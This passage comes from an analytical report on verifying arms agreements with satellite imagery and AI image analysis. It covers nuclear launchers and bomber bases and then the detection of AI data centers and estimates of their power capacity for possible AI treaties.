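Morić and Korda also say that satellites can increasingly photograph crews loading missiles. They cite an estimate from Sandia National Laboratories that loading a large Russian SS-18 takes about 12 hours, and simulations suggesting that commercial satellites pass over often enough to photograph such work. But Korda and his colleagues couldn't confirm the Defense Department's report that China had loaded more than 100 of its silos. With one sharp image of each silo per week, analysts would detect only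 about 7% of loadings that took 12 hours, and China's smaller missiles may take less time to load.

China gave no warning, but the proposal could require each country to announce a loading in advance. The proposal's success would therefore depend heavily on cooperation, as well as on better satellites.

### What AI would flag

Morić and Korda propose two main uses for AI. At bomber bases, radar satellites would take images in all weather, and an algorithm would find the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, a satellite with a high-resolution camera would photograph the codes on the aircraft. Human "remote inspectors" would then check that each bomber was at its declared location. Morić and Korda illustrate this with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base.

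The second task is to watch the roads around warhead storage sites. Software would compare radar images from different days and alert the remote inspectors to unusual ground disturbances. The inspected country could make traffic easier to detect by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them that trucks would push out of place. A joint commission like the one under New START would handle disputes.

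Both jobs are easier than the Missouri team's search for air-defense sites, because the algorithm would monitor known places whose owners wanted it to succeed. But false alarms would do more harm than wasting a reviewer's time. Under an arms agreement, if reviewers couldn't explain an alarm from the images, one nuclear power might question another's honesty.

If software compared new radar images of 50 storage sites every four days, it would make about 4,560 comparisons a year. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them, the inspectors would have about 91 false alarms to resolve. They could dismiss many by looking at another image, but some would remain. The proposal doesn't include an acceptable error rate or a way for the two sides to agree on one.

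It also doesn't specify which images the algorithm should learn from, and that choice could affect the counts in ways neither government intended. For example, an algorithm trained mostly on images of dry runways might miss some bombers when it snowed, and the lower count could look like a secret deployment. The engineer Sara Al-Sayed is studying how biased training data could affect the interpretation of images of strategic weapons, according to her Union of Concerned Scientists staff profile.

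The agreement could produce some of the missing data. Each time an inspector read a bomber's code, the image would become a reliable labelled example. But the two governments would still need to decide whether to share one program or each train their own. They might disagree about the same aircraft if they used separate programs, while sharing one would require each to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

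### What inspectors could do that satellites can't

Inspectors on the ground could read a missile's identification tag and look inside any building large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. If the hosts said an object on a missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with radiation detectors. A satellite hundreds of kilometers away can do none of this. Analysts could use satellite images to set an upper limit on the number of warheads by counting every re-entry vehicle as nuclear.

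Morić and Korda argue that on-site inspections rarely uncover violations and that a government's refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign. But inspections may uncover few violations because they discourage governments from cheating. Morić and Korda also say that their scheme could provide the same degree of transparency as New START, but their statement elsewhere that it would at first be less likely to detect violations is better supported.

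States can conceal weapons and deceive observers under any such agreement. Morić and Korda accept that small violations might escape notice but think large ones would require too much hidden work and equipment to stay secret for long.

More frequent checks could make up for some of the lost detail, because a satellite disrupts a base less than a team of visitors does. If observers choose missiles at random, the approximate chance that they catch at least one violation is:

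chance = 1 − (1 − f × q)ⁿ

Here f is the share of missiles that violate the rules, q is the chance that a check of such a missile detects the violation, and n is the number of checks. If 5% of missiles violate the rules, ten perfect inspections have a 40% chance of catching at least one. Fifty satellite checks, each with only a 50% chance of detecting a violation when there is one, have a 72% chance. But if satellites can't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a harmless object of the same shape, q is zero and more checks don't help.

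The proposal would also cover weapons that New START left out. Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic warheads, meant for shorter-range weapons, and the United States has about 200. Inspecting them all would mean visiting many more sites, which the Federation of American Scientists warns could be expensive for the visitors and disruptive for the hosts. Morić and Korda suggest starting with visits to places where a government says it keeps no nuclear weapons. After inspectors had confirmed this, satellites would monitor the sites for new construction or large deliveries. This plan is more convincing than one with no inspectors, because satellite images alone could only suggest that a site held no nuclear weapons.

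### Whether computer vision is ready

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organization that studies technology and national security, thinks the main obstacle is institutional. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) argues that the United States has tried to automate image analysis for more than sixty years and that the technology is now mature, but that intelligence and defense agencies still rely mostly on people. It calls this gap a "strategic vulnerability".

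The agencies do use some of these tools. The Washington Times reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had given the satellite company Vantor a $5.3 million contract for AI that detects changes in images. This is consistent with SCSP's claim, since an agency can buy a tool for one program and still do most of its work by hand.

The technology's maturity depends on the task. SCSP names detecting changes from a known baseline over wide areas and following objects over time as two proven uses. Software has also long detected ships and aircraft automatically, but Stanford HAI found very little AI-assisted analysis for monitoring nuclear weapons. Counting bombers at a known base is close to the established uses, unlike finding a rare weapons site in a large region.

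The Missouri team's 2020 search came close to being practical, since it produced a list that one person could review in about a minute. But it covered a single region with 16 known sites, and later academic tests don't show how much better newer software would do across a whole country. Government agencies may have stronger results that they keep secret.

### Synthetic images

Evidence is lacking partly because there are few real sites to learn from, and frequent sharp images of them are expensive. In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) tried making their own images for a tabletop exercise. Players would work through invented cases and try to tell from the images whether countries were keeping or breaking an agreement.

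They began with Unity, software for making video games. A program arranged simple 3D models of a reactor, cooling towers, stacks and other buildings on a grid, and could produce a new virtual nuclear power plant in less than a second. It could also add cars and steam to make the plant look busier. The team could then choose the camera angle, time of day and cloud cover.

These pictures looked like a plain computer model, so the team used an image generator to add realistic surfaces. They gave it the outlines of the buildings or a map of their distance from the camera, which preserved the layout, and a written request such as "Satellite image of a nuclear power plant". They changed the season by changing the request, and sometimes added a real satellite photograph for the generator to imitate. The generator tended to lose small details such as clouds, steam and parked cars, so the team copied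 these back from the original picture. Choosing the best settings and restoring the details by hand took several minutes per image.

The result was still recognizably artificial, with overly simple streets, lopsided buildings and some inconsistent shadows. When the team gave the written request too much weight, the generator sometimes put an autumn or winter landscape behind the plant, as if photographed from near the ground. The team thought this happened because the generator had been trained on relatively few satellite images.

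The images also weren't ready for the exercise. Hoster and colleagues still wanted to imitate the limits of real cameras, add infrared and radar images, and produce a series showing the same plant over time. The series matters most because verifying an arms agreement often depends on noticing a change.

The same method could help train a detector. The software places every building, so it can label them automatically and show the same plant in many kinds of weather. Hoster and colleagues note that researchers at Sandia had already used a game engine to make training pictures of containers for uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in making nuclear fuel. But thousands of synthetic images are not thousands of independent examples. If the designers picture every nuclear plant with large cooling towers, a detector trained on those images may miss plants without them. Hoster and colleagues warn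 of this bias in their own images. A fair test would be to train one detector with synthetic images and another without them, then compare both on real sites that neither had seen.

As the images improve, someone could also use this technique to show a secret plant that does not exist or to make a real one look idle. Glaser and Nguyen, who worked on the same project, placed citizen monitoring in an era of "synthetic media and deepfakes" in *Citizen-Based Monitoring for Peace & Security* (2023). Korda also lists deepfakes and manipulated satellite images among the dangers for open-source analysts.

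A government with its own satellites can check a suspect image by taking another, but outside researchers may have to buy one from a second company. That is harder when companies withhold images, as some did during the 2026 war with Iran. Saving a file with its hash doesn't show that the image is real, because it may have been fake from the start. Convincing fakes would also make it easier for a government to dismiss a real image, so treaty partners would need to agree beforehand on how to verify an image's source.

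### Finding launchers for an attack

Mobile missile launchers and submarines help deter a nuclear attack because the attacker can't be sure of finding them all. A tool that can find them to verify an agreement may also help an attacker target them. MizarVision's publication of AI-labelled images of American bases in the 2026 war raised a similar concern about conventional forces.

Cooperative monitoring might make this danger worse. Training a detector requires confirmed examples, which are scarce for military objects. Under Morić and Korda's proposal, each country would repeatedly bring marked launchers into the open for the other's satellites to photograph. Each would collect confirmed images of the other's launchers in different seasons and weather. It could then use those images to train a detector, and use the detector in a crisis to look for launchers away from their bases.

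The detector could do harm even if it weren't very accurate. A government that feared losing its launchers might send them out early in a crisis, build more of them or prepare to fire sooner. Another government could mistake any of these steps for preparations to attack. Guests on the 80,000 Hours podcast argued that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries.

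Morić and Korda's proposal offers some protection against this. Only launchers at their bases would have to appear in the images, and the owner could remove or cover their markings before sending them on patrol. New START already required Russia to declare those bases, so the images would reveal little about where launchers are hidden. Verification can also use images that are hours or days old, while attacking a moving launcher requires its current position.

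Refusing an agreement wouldn't remove the danger either, since both governments would keep their satellites and continue to improve their software. Moric, in *Advances in Earth Observation Capabilities and their Impact on Nuclear Stability*, argues that better observation will make relations between nuclear powers more predictable. The early Cold War partly supports this view. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the 1940s and 1950s as a time when neither side could verify the other's weapons and the only safe assumption was the worst case. Public images can also help people judge whether a nuclear threat matches what a country's forces are doing, as The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* argues about Russia.

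These replies address the location of launchers better than the training images. Governments could reduce the risk from training images by exposing launchers less often, accepting blurrier images or checking only a sample, but each would weaken verification. The risk would also grow if governments adopted one of Morić and Korda's longer-term ideas, continuous satellite monitoring of all traffic in and out of warhead stores. A network that could follow every truck leaving a store could probably follow missile launchers too.

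The danger is greatest for countries with few launchers. If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it would have a 60% chance of destroying all of a country's launchers if there were ten, but only a 0.6% chance if there were 100, of which about five would survive on average. In reality the chances would not be independent, because one weakness in how a country hides its launchers could expose many at once. Morić and Korda hope that smaller nuclear powers, including India and Pakistan, might eventually join such an arrangement, but those countries would have more to fear from it than Russia or the United States.

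## What carries over to monitoring AI agreements

Governments may one day want to verify limits on AI as well as on missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the two problems and focuses on agreements about training, in which developers build a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips. One rule Baker imagines would require an independent safety auditor to approve in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Another would require developers to stop training a model once its hacking ability reached a set level on a test.

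To enforce either rule, monitors would need to know where the chips are, how many there are and what they are computing. Satellite images can often show where a large group of chips is and roughly how large it is, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

Nuclear inspectors learned that checking declared sites isn't enough. Under nonproliferation treaties, governments declare their nuclear material and inspectors verify those declarations. Baker writes that an early version of this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then made it easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version, although an undetected violation wouldn't appear in that record.

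An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a government declared 50 data centers and hid another. Baker proposes checking the declared ones with inspections and with built-in chip mechanisms that still need research. He thinks with enough preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Nearly all countries have disclosed their nuclear power facilities, for example, so asking them to disclose data centers would have a precedent. But he expects governments to accept less costly verification for AI, because they have treated it as a lower priority.

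Satellites could help look for undeclared sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one layer of verification for future AI agreements. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has its own image analysts. The paper doesn't propose specific limits or a way to settle disputes.

### What a data center looks like from above

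The largest AI data centers can use as much electricity as a city, and nearly all of that energy turns into heat. The equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat is mostly outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research group that publishes data on AI, describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
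- backup generators, usually in a row beside the building
- a substation, which in the United States is usually an open gray slab with boxes and cables, and in China is often inside a building

A nearby substation might serve something else, and some data centers have their chillers indoors. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

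Analysts need sharp images to see most of this. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 m wide spans 11 pixels at 0.5 m per pixel but fewer than two at 3 m per pixel. The small fans on air-cooled chillers are usually clear only at 0.3 m per pixel or better. Coarser images can still show cleared land and new roofs.

The Federation tested this on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and a free European satellite image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, but crews could have made progress in the 18 days before Khazna's statement. Images from late May and June are better evidence against the claim because they show crews still working on the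 foundations. The steel frame appeared to be nearing completion only in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The Federation's other case comes closer to verifying a limit. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Authorities approved 15 permanent ones that July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

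Outsiders could settle this case because turbines stand outdoors, the limit applied to the turbines themselves, and everyone knew where the data center was. An AI agreement would probably limit something inside the data center. Foreign monitors also couldn't count on permission to fly over it.

### How Epoch AI tracks data centers

Epoch AI launched a public database of large data centers in November 2025, the nearest thing to open monitoring of an AI agreement. It finds most sites through company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media. It then uses satellite images to locate the buildings and follow their construction.

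Epoch's researchers found some data centers by starting from a known area, much like the search for the North Korean launcher hall. A *New York Times* article alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. When they learned that some were in Madison County, they looked there for cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon data center in Indiana. They discovered other Amazon and Microsoft sites while examining the area around a Meta data center in Ohio. These searches don't show how many data centers Epoch would find if it searched a whole country without tips.

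Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products to relate the number and size of fans to cooling capacity. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

IT power is the electrical capacity available for the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

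At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 211.7 MW using Epoch's conversion factors, which is within 1% of the first estimate. Cooling capacity must lie between IT power and total facility power, so if total facility power is assumed to be 1.2 times IT power, IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

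Most estimates are less certain. Epoch thinks an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It reports that its cooling model's estimates fall between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. But its researchers adjusted the model using those reference values after finding larger errors, so the comparison isn't an independent test.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's model once gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings pose the opposite problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

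Epoch's researchers check the images against permits where they can. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these list the number and capacity of the generators. The backup capacity is sometimes well below the site's peak power, so it can't replace the other evidence. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave total power estimates between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. A government hiding a data center wouldn't publish such permits.

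In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, used by Anthropic, first at about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, xAI's newer Memphis site, was second at about 946 MW. Epoch AI's database page instead lists Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. If the 946 MW estimate had an error factor of 1.4, Colossus 2's true capacity could have been anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW, so the November order of the top two was uncertain.

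The estimates also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the estimate for Abilene rose from 421 to 618 MW on 28 October, when the researchers revised it, and to 824 MW on 1 November, when more of the site came into use. Someone enforcing a limit of 500 MW would have seen the site go from below the limit to well above it in less than a week, partly because of a correction.

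On 6 November 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. It can estimate this share because it has a separate estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold. Researchers looking for missile sites have no comparable total. Much of the missing capacity is probably not secret, since Epoch concentrates on the United States, on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and on those with at least about 100 MW. Under an agreement, similar accounting could reveal that chips were missing but not where they had gone, and it would not count chips that a country had made in secret.

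### Programs that recognize data centers

Researchers have published little on detecting data centers automatically. The Federation of American Scientists calls practical detection "primarily conceptual at present" and doubts that analysts could find large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too ordinary. The trained image analyst who wrote its assessment had also contributed to Epoch's database, so the assessment and the database aren't fully independent sources on what images can show.

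An early attempt, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016), used a support vector machine instead of a neural network. A support vector machine is a program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Buskirk built a data set from 79 Landsat 8 scenes and used two methods to produce measurements for the program to classify. One measured how brightness changed around circles centered on a point. The other sampled rings around the point and used a Fourier transform to describe the repeating patterns in them. The thesis abstract gives no accuracy figure. At Landsat's resolution of 30 m per pixel, a 300 m building would be about ten pixels long, and its cooling fans would not be visible.

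Newer image models might make better use of small details. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tested a method on 800 images of six kinds of industrial facility in the United States, India and China. A language model first describes the parts expected at each kind of facility and chooses a scale for viewing each part. A second model, which can process images, then scores each part on whether it is visible. The program averages these scores to identify the facility.

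To find a small part of an image covering about 4 square km, the program divides the image into quarters, selects the most promising quarter and repeats this until it reaches the chosen scale. Examining every region through four rounds of division would mean scoring 341 regions. Following one quarter each time avoids most of that work, but a wrong choice early in the search can make the program miss the part it is meant to find.

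Mondal and colleagues found that asking the image model how confident it was didn't help. In 35,200 answers, it reported at least 90% confidence almost every time, and its average was about 93% whether it judged the part present or absent. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "yes" and "no" instead:

score = exp(y/T) ÷ [exp(y/T) + exp(n/T)]

Here y and n are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", and T controls how strongly the difference between them affects the result. The full method beat the best earlier training-free methods by more than 10 percentage points in average F1 score.

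An analyst could adapt this method to a new data-center design by changing the written description. But every image in the main test showed one of the six kinds of facility, so the results don't measure how often the program would mistake an ordinary warehouse for one of them, which is the error rate that matters most in a national search.

Training a specialized detector may be more practical than the Federation suggests, because many data centers are already known. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used Baxtel's commercial list of 675 large American sites, far more examples than the Missouri team had. But a detector trained on American data centers might do poorly in a country with different buildings and cooling systems.

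### An invented national search

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 400,000 industrial buildings outside its declared data centers, and that ten of them are undeclared data centers, a base rate of one in 40,000. A detector finds 80% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other buildings. Analysts then examine sharp images of everything it flagged and reject 95% of the wrongly flagged buildings. Thermal images and public records let them reject 80% of the wrongly flagged buildings that remain. The analysts never reject a real data center, which is an optimistic assumption.

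| Stage | Data centers still on the list | False suspects | Share of suspects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings | 10 | 399,990 | 0.0025% |
| After the detector | 8 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |
| After sharp images | 8 | about 100 | 7.4% |
| After thermal images and records | 8 | about 20 | 28.6% |

At five minutes per building, the analysts would need about 167 hours to examine the detector's list. That is manageable, even though the detector's precision is less than a tenth of the 4.5% that the Missouri site detector achieved in 2020. Deciding what to do with the final 28 suspects is harder, because 20 are false positives and the analysts can't tell which. If the country had no undeclared data centers, the same search would leave about 20 suspects.

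Hidden sites that resemble ordinary factories would be harder to find. If the detector flagged only 20% of them, the final list would include two hidden sites and the same 20 false suspects, and would miss the other eight sites.

Later searches would be easier if analysts checked only new buildings. If 2% of the country's industrial buildings were new each year, the detector would wrongly flag about 40 of them, and the later checks would reduce that number to fewer than one. This approach suits satellite images, which show construction better than indoor activity. But analysts would miss any data centers the government installed in buildings they had already cleared.

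### Comparing data centers with missile sites

| | Missile sites | Large AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Air-defense sites about 250 m across; Yumen silo field about 1,110 square km | The announced Ajman footprint equals a square about 316 m on each side; campuses can be much larger |
| Shape | Chinese air-defense sites mostly share a recognizable layout | Layout varies by company, country and cooling system |
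| Labelled examples | 94 sites for the 2017 Chinese detector | 675 sites on one American commercial list |
| Public records | Usually few, because militaries keep them secret | Often permits, utility announcements and company statements, but fewer in secretive countries |
| Hiding in ordinary buildings | Possible for mobile launchers, difficult for silos and launch pads | Easier, especially for smaller data centers |

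Large data centers are therefore not especially hard to see, but they are easier to mistake for something else. They are also rare. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the firm has identified more than 350 publicly announced campuses above 100 MW since early 2021, some of which may be unfinished.

Analysts would also have limited time to find an undeclared site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, developers can build a working data center on empty land in less than two years. The Yumen silo field went unreported for 15 to 16 months. A similar delay could let a government finish most of a data center before outsiders noticed it.

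A government could also divide its chips among smaller sites. Fifty 20 MW sites would have the same total power as one 1 GW site, but each would fall below Epoch's usual threshold. They might be less useful for training, because chips working on the same model have to exchange a lot of data. Satellite images wouldn't show whether buried cables connected the sites.

A data center's power use and heat would be harder to hide than its chips. Thermal images could help detect the heat, and the Federation notes that the company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take them at up to 3.5 m resolution. Factories also release heat, though, so a warm roof alone wouldn't identify a data center.

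### What the chips are doing

Images of a data center reveal little about its use. For two sites in Inner Mongolia, the reported purpose comes from people's accounts, which the images can't confirm. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data center whose operator says it handles work related to training. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes another that the AI company DeepSeek is building. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there for inference (answering users' requests) and currently has no plans to use them for training.

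Data centers differ from missile sites mainly in having several uses. A picture of a closed silo may not show whether it holds a missile, but the silo has few other uses. Developers can use the same data center for experiments, training and inference, and can switch between them by loading different software. They can also run several jobs at once, so a site that is training a model may not be using all its chips for training.

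Images can sometimes show whether a data center is running. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), colored streaks on cooling fans showed that the fans were turning. This is probably the same color-filter effect that helped Synthetaic find the Chinese balloon. Epoch's researchers also looked for water vapor and parked cars. But they estimated how many chips one planned building would hold by multiplying its reported capacity of 100,000 by a reported occupancy rate of about 76%.

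Estimates of a data center's computing power can change greatly even when nothing visible has changed. In November 2026 Epoch revised its figures for another Huawei data center, at Wuhu in China. It lowered its estimate of electrical power by only 1%, from 199 to 197 MW, but lowered its estimate of computing capacity by 45%, from the equivalent of 97,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 53,000. Epoch had changed its assumptions about which chips were inside. An agreement that limited computing power would depend on such assumptions unless inspectors could examine the chips.

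Governments could limit the electrical capacity of each site instead, because outsiders can estimate it more directly. But this limit would also restrict data centers that only run finished models, and there would still be disputes over sites near the limit. If the limit were 500 MW, an estimate of 600 MW would be consistent with a true capacity of about 430 to 840 MW, while an estimate of 1 GW would be much stronger evidence of a violation. Owners could reduce the uncertainty by leaving their cooling equipment uncovered, a version of Morić and Korda's cooperative technical means.

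Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are skeptical that nuclear verification can carry over directly to AI. They give the example of the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test that can reliably detect a harmful outcome before it happens. They are concerned mainly with military AI systems, not with finding data centers, but training and inference can also look the same from outside. Baker's proposed chip mechanisms might eventually provide a measurement that distinguishes them.

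### Deterrence and false accusations

Supporters of open monitoring can argue that it would discourage governments from building large secret data centers. Epoch estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and a government might hesitate to spend that much if anyone with satellite images could expose the site before it opened. The Memphis turbines offer some support, since xAI removed equipment after photographs and public complaints. But xAI had to answer to local regulators, while a government hiding a data center might not.

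China's silo fields are a less encouraging example, because construction continued after outsiders found them. China had not signed an agreement banning the silos, so discovery carried little penalty. Satellite monitoring would be a better deterrent if an agreement specified the consequences of having an undeclared site. Even then, governments might respond by moving the work to smaller sites or existing buildings instead of giving it up.

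The argument against open monitoring is that it would produce accusations outsiders couldn't settle. Epoch had other information to show that its 1.5 GW estimate for Fairwater was wrong. If it had made the same mistake about a building in a secretive country, rivals might have treated the figure as evidence of a violation. The accused government could deny the violation, but proving its case might expose commercial or military secrets. Guides for open-source analysts don't specify how low a detector's error rate should be before someone publishes such a claim.

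An inspection can settle a dispute about a building, as the American visit to Kumchang-ri did in North Korea. Inspectors would find it harder to establish what a data center had computed before they arrived. Inspecting all 28 suspected sites in the invented example would also take more than a year and a half at New START's limit of 18 visits a year, and 20 of those sites would be innocent. Baker thinks governments would be more willing to accept such visits if inspectors could check the chips without seeing the owner's software or data, but researchers first have to develop ways to do that.
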